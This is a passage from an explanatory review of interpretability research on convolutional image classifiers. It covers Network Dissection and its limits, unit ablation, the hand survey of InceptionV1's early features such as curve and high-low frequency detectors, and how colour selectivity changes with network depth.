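$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{grass}} = \frac{3{,}000}{5{,}000 + 20{,}000 - 3{,}000} \approx 0.14$$

and the unit easily qualifies as a grass detector. But suppose also that all 5,000 active pixels are green, and that green covers 100,000 pixels. The score for green is 5,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.05. "Grass" wins, although two-fifths of the active pixels are not grass and every one of them is green.

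In Network Dissection, a unit can be active at only 0.5% of positions, so it must miss most of any common concept. If a concept covers a share $p$ of all pixels, no unit can score more than about $0.005/p$ for it. Every pixel is assigned one of eleven colours, so an average colour covers about 9% of pixels, and a unit that responded only to that colour could score at most 0.055. For a colour that covers more than 12.5% of pixels, no unit could reach 0.04. Network Dissection therefore probably undercounts colour units.

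### Labels at each depth

In an extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) sorted the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. They included only units for which people had agreed on a description. The last row gives the share of these units' Network Dissection labels that human raters accepted.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
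|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Automatic labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The share of interpretable units labelled as colour falls from 63% in conv1 to 6% in conv5, while the share labelled as objects rises from 4% to 59%. The texture share peaks at 42% in conv2, although conv4 has the most texture units.

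The broad trend is believable, but the numbers for the early and middle layers are unreliable. Conv1's filters are 11 pixels wide, too small for most recognisable objects, and raters accepted none of the automatic labels for its two "object" units. In conv3, they accepted only 57% of the labels for object units.

The trend towards objects also appears in VGG-16, GoogLeNet and a 152-layer ResNet. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used an updated version of the method on a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. They counted distinct concepts with at least one matching unit, rather than units:

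| VGG-16 layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3, the last convolutional layer | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

So eight of the eleven colours still had a matching unit in the last convolutional layer. The two tables are not directly comparable, because the updated method marks the top 1% of positions and gets its labels from a segmentation network, which assigns a concept to each pixel.

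The training task also affects the labels units receive. In the extended study, networks trained on places had more distinct detectors than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour greyscale photographs developed almost no colour units, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

### Rotating the axes

We can treat a layer's activations at one position as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Suppose one unit responds to red and another to stripes. Rotating their axes by 45 degrees produces two new units, one proportional to the sum of the old activations and the other to their difference. A linear probe can still read redness perfectly by combining the new units, but neither of them matches a single concept.

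The original Network Dissection study applied a random rotation to all 256 axes of AlexNet's conv5. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the layers after conv5, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the later layers could use the rotated activations almost as well as the original ones.

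Earlier researchers believed that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units, based on the images that activated each combination most. In the rotated layer, the top images for one combination consistently showed heads, but across the whole dataset the combination overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did.

The experiment compares units only with random directions, so other directions could match concepts better than units do. It also shows that probes and unit labels can give different results without either being wrong. A probe may still read colour easily from a layer with no colour units, because the colour information may be spread over many units.

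### When labels mislead

A unit can only get a label that is on the list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that a unit matching a concept missing from the list would score poorly. Broden has 584 object labels but only 47 textures and 11 colours. The updated list has 1,452 parts and no textures, so a unit that detects stripes would get either a label for something else or no label.

Network Dissection may also match a unit with the wrong concept. Researchers who sorted the units in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer by hand found many that seemed to respond to curves, boundaries or eyes, but Network Dissection matched these units weakly with whole objects. Its best match for unit 372 was "cat", although the unit seems to respond to whiskers pointing left. Mistakes like these make object detectors appear to emerge in earlier layers than they do.

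Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that changing the 0.04 cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank against each other. This supports comparisons between networks, but not the claim that a particular unit detects an object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) challenged that claim in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They began with a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer for which 59 of the 60 most activating photographs showed monarch butterflies. Those 59 were only 5% of the monarchs in the dataset, and another 6% did not activate the unit at all. When the activation threshold was low enough to include most monarchs, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. The units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 were no more selective.

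In the 2020 study, by contrast, a single VGG-16 unit distinguished ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from the other 998 with 85.6% accuracy. Both results can be true, because that accuracy figure gives equal weight to aeroplanes and everything else. If the unit has the same error rate for both groups, 14.4% of the other images exceed its threshold. Those images so outnumber the aeroplanes that about 99% of the images above the threshold would not show an aeroplane. The unit's activation does provide evidence about aeroplanes, but calling the unit a "detector" overstates how selective it is.

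### Labels without a fixed list

Newer methods write a description instead of choosing a label from a list. Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) present in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, combines three existing models:

1. An image-captioning model describes the images that activate the unit most, including crops around the active regions.
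2. A language model summarises what the captions have in common and proposes five descriptions.
3. An image generator makes ten pictures for each description, and the network processes them. The method chooses a description mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the unit.

If a unit responds to grass but the captions all mention cows, pictures made from "grass" should still activate it more than pictures made from "cows".

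Bai and colleagues tested the descriptions by showing people the ten images that most activated each of 800 ResNet-50 units and asking them to rate the descriptions on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.15, compared with 3.67 for the best older method and 3.14 for Network Dissection. In a smaller test, the average was 3.54 for units in the first of four groups of layers and at least 4.00 in each of the others, so early units again seem hardest to describe.

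Ratings like these can miss that a label is too broad, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Suppose a unit responds to images of two dogs and a cat but not to images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A rater who sees only the three activating images would find "animal" as accurate as "pet". IoU, computed over all six images, is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures by randomly removing correct labels or adding wrong ones. Only five, including IoU, reliably detected these errors.

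Human descriptions of units are also an unreliable standard for judging labelling methods. Bai and colleagues scored several methods against an existing set of human descriptions and found that labelling every unit "depictions" scored higher than all of them. The output layer allows a more reliable test because each of its units has a known label. On that layer, Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions were closer to the correct names than those of MILAN, an older method that also writes descriptions. This result does not show how well Describe-and-Dissect works on early layers, where the features may have no common name.

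### Testing use by removing units

A probe or unit label can show that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment that showed this directly in language models. Researchers built a training set in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still read that property from the trained model.

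Ablation tests whether a network uses a unit by switching the unit off and measuring how the output changes. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues set units in VGG-16's conv5_3 to zero without retraining the network, then measured how accurately the network could tell each kind of place from all the others, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Units removed from conv5_3 | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
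|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

The four most important units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important units lowered overall accuracy across all 365 kinds of place only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for the other kinds of place. Removing the 20 most important units for each kind lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

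The small effect on overall accuracy explains an earlier disagreement about whether class-selective units matter. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that units selective for one class mattered no more to overall accuracy than other units, and they warned that studying such units could be misleading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed the finding but also measured accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on places, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

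These experiments show that the network uses the units, but not that the labels are right. The "snow" unit might respond to any large white area, and removing it would still damage recognition of ski resorts. To check, a researcher would have to change the images, for example by showing the network white sand. Ablation can also underestimate a cue's importance when several units carry it, as they do for heads and aeroplanes in VGG-16.

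The number of units that share a label is a poor guide to what the network uses. In a ResNet-50 trained on satellite images, Bai and colleagues found that 42% of the units in the last group of layers had the label "fishing". Removing all of them left accuracy unchanged at 95.3% overall and in each of the ten categories. Removing the 30% with "pink" or "purple" in their labels cut accuracy to 24.3%. This drop may not mean that the network relies on those colours, because removing so many active units could be damaging whatever they respond to. A fair test would compare it with removing the same number of other active units.

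## Which features appear from the first layer to the last?

Network Dissection can only assign names that are already on its list. Researchers in OpenAI's Circuits project worked more slowly, examining all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 by hand. For each unit, they looked at feature visualisations, photographs that activate it, and its weights to the layers before and after. They then grouped similar units into families, such as units that respond to the same edge at different angles.

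The survey covers about a tenth of the network's units and records judgements rather than measurements. The researchers spent months on a few units and only minutes on many others. They suspect that some of the families reflect real structure in the network, but they regard many as just convenient categories or have little confidence in them.

The table lists features that first appear in each layer. The receptive fields come from applying the formula given earlier to the widest filters in each layer.

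| Layer | Units | Receptive field (pixels wide) | New features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 | Edges at exact positions, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 | Edges that tolerate shifts and reversed contrast |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | up to 59 | Changes from fine to coarse detail, absence of colour, triangles, small circles |
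| mixed3b | 480 | up to 91 | Object boundaries, parted fur, spirals, crude heads |

### Edges and colour contrasts

Gabor filters and colour-contrast units dominate conv2d0, as they do the first layer of every vision network the researchers had examined. A Gabor filter's weights form light and dark stripes at one angle, fading out from the centre, and it responds to edges and stripes at that angle. A colour-contrast unit responds to one colour on one side and a nearly opposite colour on the other, such as blue beside yellow. Together, the two kinds of unit make up 85% of the layer, according to *Distill*, a summary of the survey in the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

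A single Gabor filter misses many edges. Take a filter three pixels wide with the weights −1, 2 and −1, and a second filter with the opposite weights, 1, −2 and 1. Here is how they respond to a dark region (0) next to a light one (100):

| Pixels | First filter | First filter after ReLU | Opposite filter after ReLU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0, 0, 100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
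| 100, 0, 0 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100, 100, 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the edge moves by one pixel, the first filter goes silent and the opposite one takes over. The same happens when light and dark change places. A unit that adds the two responds to all four edges and still ignores the uniform patch. In general,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = |z|$$

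so the sum keeps the strength of the edge and discards its sign.

The second layer, conv2d1, does this kind of addition. Its filters cover a single position, so each of its units has one weight for each conv2d0 unit. The survey's "complex Gabor" units have positive weights for several Gabor filters at similar angles, including pairs with light and dark reversed. They resemble the complex cells of the visual cortex and work the same way as the AlexNet unit that responds equally to a square and its negative.

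### From lines to simple textures

In conv2d2, filters three positions wide can combine edges in different places. About 25% of the units respond best to a single long line. Others respond to tiny curves, corners and diverging lines, and one responds to a very small circle. In the feature visualisations, the curves are made of short, straight Gabor segments. The units also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their feature. For example, a line unit is somewhat active when a small curve touches the line's position.

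Texture units become a major part of this layer. Some respond to hatching, others to generally fine or coarse patterns, and a handful to different textures on the two sides of their receptive field. Colour units also become more elaborate. Centre-surround units, for example, respond to one colour in the middle with the opposite colour around it. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trace these units to colour-contrast units at many angles, whose weights are arranged in a ring. They found centre-surround units for various hues as late as the network's seventh or eighth layer.

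### Detecting the absence of colour

The red-minus-blue filter from the first section gives zero for grey, but it also gives zero for magenta, where red and blue are equal. No single colour contrast can therefore identify grey. Some units in mixed3a solve this by combining many colour units, almost all of them through negative weights. In simplified form, such a unit computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b - \sum_i w_i c_i\Big)$$

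where $c_i$ is the activation of colour unit $i$, each $w_i$ is positive and $b$ is a positive constant. Suppose $b$ is 50 and every $w_i$ is 1. A grey patch activates none of the colour units, so the result is 50. An orange patch might activate a red unit at 60 and a yellow one at 40, which gives −50, and ReLU turns this into zero. A faint tint that activates one colour unit at 10 still leaves 40.

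The unit is therefore active when no colour is present. This works because ReLU has removed negative values from the inputs, so one colour cannot offset another.

Before mixed3a, colour units mostly compare a colour with its opposite. From this layer on, many compare a colour with the absence of colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) counts nine units in mixed3a (about 4% of the layer) that distinguish black and white from colour. Later units combine these to detect a colourless centre with a coloured surround, or the reverse. The network could also use the black-and-white units to recognise greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. One later unit responds to black-and-white portraits.

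### From texture changes to object boundaries

Fifteen other units in mixed3a, or 6%, respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurry content on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes them as an unexpected family. One of them responds strongly to photographs of a microphone's mesh and a hummingbird's head feathers against blurred backgrounds. The units also respond where there is no object boundary, for example to the text of a watermark. When the researchers generated patterns with fine waves on one side and broad waves on the other, each unit responded only within a limited range of angles, but together the units covered all 360 degrees.

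The weights explain how this works. The strongest inputs from conv2d2 fall into two groups, one that responds to fine patterns and one that responds to coarse patterns, largely whatever their angle. For a unit that responds to coarse detail on the left and fine detail on the right, the calculation is roughly

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big[(C_{\text{left}} - F_{\text{left}}) + (F_{\text{right}} - C_{\text{right}})\big]$$

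where $C$ and $F$ are the combined activations of the coarse and fine groups on each side. A uniform texture gives zero, because the two sides cancel. Rotating the arrangement of the weights produces the other members of the family.

In the next layer, mixed3b, these units mainly help to detect object boundaries. Of the 20 mixed3b units with the strongest weights from the high-low family, eight help detect boundaries. Unit 345 responds to vertical boundaries, and its inputs include edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines as well as changes in detail. Fine detail on either side of the boundary excites it, so it combines units with opposite preferences, much as the complex Gabors do. An experiment that removes colour or texture from an image could therefore also weaken units that respond to shape.

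Mixed3b also contains units for fur that parts in a particular direction. They combine simpler fur units from mixed3a to detect hairs at different angles meeting in the right place. These units are hard to classify as detecting either texture or local shape, because they respond to how the hairs are arranged and not only to the presence of fur. The researchers suspect that they are specific to ImageNet, which has many pictures of dogs.

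The layer has crude detectors for small heads, along with circles, spirals, S-shapes and sharp bumps, but it still has plain colour units. Many of its units are hard to describe. Some seem to be partly formed detectors for an animal's body part but also respond to many other things, so neither a simple visual pattern nor an object name fits them.

### Testing the curve detectors

The Circuits researchers studied ten curve detectors in mixed3b far more thoroughly than any other family. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, at a different angle from the others. The units detect arcs because their receptive fields, at 91 pixels wide, are too small to contain a whole circle of that radius.

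*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that curve detectors do respond to curves. Feature visualisation always produced curves, and photographs that strongly activated a detector contained curves at the expected angle. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, the detector's response faded and the detector for the next angle became active.

In drawings, which allowed finer control, simple curves could push a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the drawing's colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference, and the researchers concluded that the units are largely insensitive to colour and texture. Straight lines and sharp corners produced weaker responses than curves, and gradually rounding a corner strengthened the response.

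The units are not completely indifferent to colour, as they respond somewhat more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, whatever the colours are. They also respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the marks on a clock face. Some barely visible changes in angle or curvature shifted their activation by several standard deviations.

A researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, to test how unit 379 responds to photographs. Patches that strongly activated the unit reliably contained a curve. But strong activations are rare, and most patches with curves activated the unit weakly or not at all, much as many monarch butterflies barely activated the supposed monarch detector. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to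 subtle curves that the sorter missed. This is plausible, since an analysis of the unit's inputs revealed faint curves in many of those patches, but it makes the figure dependent on their interpretation.

The three remaining arguments come from the weights. Each curve detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. The positive weights from detectors at the same angle lie along an arc, so the unit responds when small pieces of curve line up into a larger one. The weights from detectors for the opposite curve are negative along the same arc. Later units that use the curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to match this explanation in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Its artificial curve units approximated the responses of the real ones across a range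 of radii and angles, which is unusually direct evidence that the explanation is sufficient.

The ten units leave gaps between some of their preferred angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) searched the same five layers for features carried by combinations of units and found additional curve detectors that fill several of the gaps. The search also separated one mixed3b boundary unit with a preference for fur into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. A survey of single units can therefore miss features, even in the family researchers know best.

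### Assembling dog heads and cars

No comparable survey covers the later layers, but visualisations published with *Feature Visualization* show the general progression. Object parts first appear in mixed4a, among complex patterns, followed by wheels in mixed4c and snouts in mixed4d. In mixed4e, some units respond to particular kinds of animal, and others to several unrelated things. By mixed4b, the widest receptive fields exceed the 224-pixel image.

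In early layers, families of related features mostly contain rotated copies of one feature. In the middle layers, Olah and colleagues more often found mirrored pairs, such as a snout pointing left and a snout pointing right. This is probably because edges occur at every angle in the training photographs, while dogs are usually upright but may face either way.

*Zoom In* follows one such pair through four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c:

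1. Separate units respond to parts of dog heads that face left and parts of dog heads that face right.
2. Over three layers, each side builds on its own earlier units and inhibits the other side, which sharpens the difference between them.
3. In the last layer, units with positive weights for both sides respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

The arrangement of the parts matters. In mixed4b, a head excites a unit for a head with a neck only if it is on the correct side of the neck. The final units also have different weights for the two directions, placed so that snouts from either side meet at the same point. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have handled both directions more simply by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

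The car detector in mixed4c is simpler. It has positive weights for window units in the upper part of its filter and for wheel units in the lower part, so it responds most to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several units that respond mainly to dogs.

Both circuits show that object units, unlike a pure texture detector, can depend on where parts are, but they do not show how much. Olah and colleagues note that some head parts also reach the later dog units without passing through the left and right pathways, and they had not yet tested their account by editing the weights. A dog unit might still respond quite strongly to a patch of fur with no head in it. Measuring how much position matters would require images with the parts rearranged.

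### Do the same families recur in other networks?

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, and saw a few early features recur in networks trained on places. They call this evidence "anecdotal" because they had not compared features systematically. Units that behave similarly can also detect different things. For example, a unit for fur texture and a unit for a dog's body could be active on nearly the same photographs.

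The case is stronger for high-low frequency detectors because their construction also recurs across networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports them 29% to 33% of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV4 and the ResNet. In AlexNet, the ResNet and another Inception network, the weights again split into a fine and a coarse component, arranged on opposite sides.

The separation of colour from black-and-white edges has the best support. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches, with no connections between them, to train it on two processors. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and colour units in the other. Voss and colleagues report that this happens whenever someone retrains AlexNet, and in other networks with a split first stage, including networks trained on images of places. InceptionV1 has no such branches, but the main difference in how its first-layer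 units connect to the second layer is also between colour and black and white. This suggests that the division forms even without branches, and that branches make it easier to see.

Architecture influences where a feature ends up within a layer. All nine of the black-and-white versus colour units in mixed3a are in the branch with 5×5 filters, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related units are in the corresponding branch, which has 96 of the 480 units. Filter size cannot fully explain this, because mixed3a's 5×5 branch should then contain curves too. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found more examples of similar features sharing a branch in every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e.

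Olah and colleagues also tested their feature families in a more demanding way. They trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the units had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because they had not tried to tune it, but the layer corresponding to mixed3b contained curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and parted fur. The design guaranteed rotated families, but not that they would contain these features. The result is a successful prediction, although both networks were trained on ImageNet.

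These comparisons provide little evidence about later layers. Network Dissection matched units with objects in several networks, but finding units with the same label in different networks does not show that those networks assemble a dog's head or a car from its parts in the same way.

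## How does the coding of colour change with depth?

The hand survey of InceptionV1 found colour units from its first layer to its fifth. It stopped well before the end of the network and did not measure how strongly each unit depends on colour. Other researchers have measured this in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. Some conclude that sensitivity to colour declines with depth, while others find that the last convolutional layer is highly sensitive to it.

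### Opponent units

A unit is colour-opponent if some colours excite it and others inhibit it. In the 1960s, physiologists found cells in the monkey brain that were excited by red and inhibited by green, or the reverse, and other cells that responded in the same opposing way to blue and yellow. The red-minus-blue filter from the first section is also colour-opponent.

A single-opponent unit makes the same colour comparison across its whole receptive field. A double-opponent unit also compares places, so it responds to a border between colours. Suppose two filters each cover two pixels. The single-opponent filter adds up red minus blue at both pixels, and the double-opponent filter takes red minus blue on the left and subtracts red minus blue on the right. If a red pixel has 200 units of red and a blue pixel has 200 of blue, the outputs before ReLU are:

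| Left pixel, right pixel | Single-opponent filter | Double-opponent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 400 | 0 |
| Blue, blue | −400 | 0 |
| Red, blue | 0 | 400 |
| Blue, red | 0 | −400 |
| Black, white | 0 | 0 |

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) point out in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* that showing a unit is opponent requires evidence of inhibition. Earlier work had described units as double-opponent because two roughly opposite hues, such as red and cyan, both excited them. Such a unit might respond to either colour without comparing them.

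### Colour and brightness in early layers

Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, measured which colour changes affect each of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters. They described colours along three uncorrelated directions taken from the pixels of the training photographs, one for brightness and two for colour. They also trained 34 new copies of the network and compared them with the standard network to see whether the results depended on one training run.

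*On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (Flachot, 2022), a doctoral thesis that describes the study more fully, reports that about half of the filters responded mostly to colour and the rest mostly to brightness. The colour filters tended to fall along the two colour directions, but the tendency was loose and visible only when the researchers pooled all 35 networks. This arrangement is efficient because one brightness value and two colour differences describe a pixel with less repetition than three channels that rise and fall together.

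The researchers also measured how completely AlexNet's two branches, described in the previous section, separate colour from brightness. In 32 of the 35 copies, the separation was greater than chance would produce. Copies with a cleaner separation were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than 0.5% across all the copies. The separation therefore seems to be a regular result of training that makes little difference to performance.

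Harris and colleagues tested whether a narrow early layer encourages opponent coding. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and varied the number of units in the second convolutional layer from 1 to 32. They measured each unit's baseline response to a black image, then presented every hue on the colour circle. A unit counted as colour-opponent if some hues raised its response above the baseline and others lowered it. They tested for spatial opponency in a similar way, using grey stripes of various angles and widths, and classed units that passed both tests as double-opponent.

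When the second layer had only one unit, that unit was colour-opponent in nearly all the networks, but opponent units were much less common in the next layer. Networks with wider second layers did not show this division between layers. In the narrow layers, most opponent units compared extreme values of the input channels, most often green against magenta.

Control experiments showed that these preferences come from training. Networks with ordinary random starting weights had no opponent units. When the researchers rotated the hues of the training images by 90 degrees, units that had preferred orange-red preferred green instead. Networks trained to read house numbers, where colour hardly matters, had fewer colour-opponent units. On ImageNet the effect appeared only partly, and only with the narrowest layers. Those networks were only 5% to 20% accurate, so they are weak evidence about the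 standard ImageNet networks.

The tests probably miss some units too. The double-opponent filter in the table gives zero for any plain colour and any grey stripe, so both tests would classify it as unresponsive. The tests may also include too many units, because Harris and colleagues set no minimum size for an effect, so a response barely below the baseline counted as inhibition.

### Counting colour-selective units

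Rafegas and colleagues based their colour selectivity index on the average image they had computed for each VGG-M unit from the crops that activate it most. They treat the colour of every pixel in the average as a point in a space with one axis for intensity and two for colour. They then find $\mathbf{v}$, the direction in which these points vary most, and measure its angle $\theta$ from the intensity axis $\mathbf{b}$:

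$$\text{index} = \frac{\theta}{90}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{b}|}{|\mathbf{v}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

The angle is in degrees, so the index runs from 0, when the pixels differ only in intensity, to 1, when they differ only in colour. The index gives more weight to pixels on which the crops agree, which helps it detect small patches of consistent colour.

Suppose a unit's average image shows a red spot, with red, green and blue values of (200, 40, 40), on a grey background of (120, 120, 120). Ignoring the weighting, the colours vary along the difference between the two, which is (80, −80, −80). The intensity axis points along (1, 1, 1). The usual version of the opponent space is a rotation of red-green-blue space, so the angle is the same in both:

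$$\frac{|80-80-80|}{\sqrt{3}\times\sqrt{80^2+80^2+80^2}}=\frac{80}{240}=\frac{1}{3}$$

The angle is therefore 70.5 degrees and the index is 0.78. For black and white stripes, the index is 0. For an average image that shades from dark red (100, 20, 20) to bright red (200, 40, 40), the index is only 0.43, although every pixel is red, because much of the variation is in intensity.

In VGG-M, Rafegas and colleagues found that the share of colour-selective units falls with depth. Multiplying the shares by the number of units in each layer gives a different impression:

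| VGG-M layer | Units | Colour-selective share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 40% | 38 |
| conv2 | 256 | 30% | 77 |
| conv3 to conv5 | 512 each | around 20% | 100 each |

So the share halves between conv1 and the deeper layers, but the number of colour-selective units more than doubles.

The index can miss a unit that depends on colour. If a unit responds equally to red and cyan patches but not to grey ones, its average image is greyish and its index is low. The index can also be too high for a unit that doesn't depend on colour. Strawberries are nearly always red, so a unit that responds only to their shape would have a red average image and a high index, even if a grey strawberry activated it just as strongly.

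A different index from the same research group avoids this second error. It measures how much a unit's activation falls when the 100 image patches that activate it most are converted to greyscale. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) describe this index and apply it to the convolutional image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They find somewhat less colour selectivity than in networks trained only to recognise objects, and suggest that learning to read text in images may have turned some colour units into pattern units.

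### Does colour really fade?

Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, reported that deeper units in AlexNet and VGG-19 were less sensitive to colour and more specific to object categories. They counted a unit as colour-sensitive if its average activation changed significantly when they converted a whole set of photographs to greyscale. By this measure, fewer than 15% of the units in any layer were colour-sensitive.

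Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, found that colour is strongly entangled with shape in deep layers. Their examples include units that respond to car wheels, faces and objects surrounded by blue sky. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a layer can have fewer colour-selective units than the one before it while those units respond to more complex combinations of colour and shape.

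Much of the difference in the numbers could come from the choice of photographs. Engilberge and colleagues used PASCAL VOC, a dataset whose categories include aeroplanes and sheep, which have no characteristic colour. In photographs without ladybirds, a deep unit that responds only to a ladybird's red shell would have an average activation near zero in both colour and greyscale, so it would seem indifferent to colour. Rafegas and colleagues would instead look at the ImageNet crops that activate the unit most, find red shells and give it a high index. Deep units tend to respond to rarer things than early ones, so averaging over a general set of photographs should underestimate their colour sensitivity more, which could by itself produce some of the decline.

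Flachot and Gegenfurtner's first study had a similar problem. They showed AlexNet coloured discs on a grey background and found that units in higher layers responded less to colour on average. But those units responded weakly to all discs. Flachot explains that their response to coloured discs rose markedly in the last convolutional layer relative to their response to grey ones. The same experiment can therefore support either a decline or an increase, depending on whether the measure is absolute or relative.

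Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, dealt with this by choosing a suitable image for every unit in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19:

1. Find the patch, among the 1.2 million training photographs, that activates the unit most.
2. Divide the patch into segments of similar colour.
3. Change the hue and strength of colour in one segment at a time, leaving the pattern of light and dark alone.
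4. Record how the unit's activation changes.

When each unit was tested with the single image patch it responds to most, colour sensitivity peaked in the last convolutional layer of all three networks. This is good evidence that the weak response to discs was due to their simple shape. However, colour might matter less in photographs that activate a unit only moderately.

The choice of images does not fully explain the disagreement, because Rafegas and colleagues also used the image crops that activated each unit most strongly, and their share of colour-selective units still fell by half. They counted units above a cut-off, whereas Flachot and Gegenfurtner measured how much activations change, and the two studies used different networks. Applying both measures to the same units would show how much of the disagreement remains. On present evidence, units that respond mainly to colour make up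 a smaller share of deeper layers, but colour still strongly affects many units that respond to objects and their parts.

### Which hues do units prefer?

In the 2021 study, colour tuning also became more complex with depth. Most colour units in the first layer of the VGG networks preferred one hue across their whole receptive field, so they resembled single-opponent cells. By the fourth layer, most were double-opponent. In AlexNet, double-opponent units were already common in the first layer. Flachot attributes the difference to receptive field size, because these units appeared once the field was around 10 pixels wide, regardless of layer. Comparing networks by layer number alone would miss this effect of size.

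Deeper units had more varied preferences. Some preferred up to three hues, each in a particular segment of the patch. Others responded to two hues, usually opposite ones, in the same segment. As Harris and colleagues warn, a unit that responds to two colours does not necessarily compare them.

In each network, early units preferred a wide range of hues, while later ones increasingly preferred blue or orange. Macaques show almost the opposite progression, from cells that prefer a narrow set of hues in the relay between the eye and the cortex to cells that prefer a wider set in the cortex. Rafegas and Vanrell reported a pattern closer to that of macaques in a trained network, with a wider sampling of hues after the first layer. Their finding concerns the step beyond that layer, so it does not rule out narrowing in later layers.

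The training photographs are a likely source of these preferences. Arias and colleagues found that the distribution of preferred hues in CLIP's image encoder closely matches that of hues in ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.965. Harris and colleagues' rotation experiment gives causal evidence in small networks, since changing the colours of the training images changed the preferences. Blue skies and water, and the orange-brown of skin, fur and wood, could plausibly favour a blue-orange axis. This does not explain why the preference strengthens in late layers, since every layer learns from the same photographs.

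### Colour categories

Hue varies continuously, but people divide it into categories such as green and blue. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, tested whether a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet does the same. They froze the network and replaced its output layer with a new colour classifier. They trained the classifier on images of words, each in a colour from one of several narrow, evenly spaced bands of hue. They then tested it on every hue and noted where its answers switched from one band to the next.

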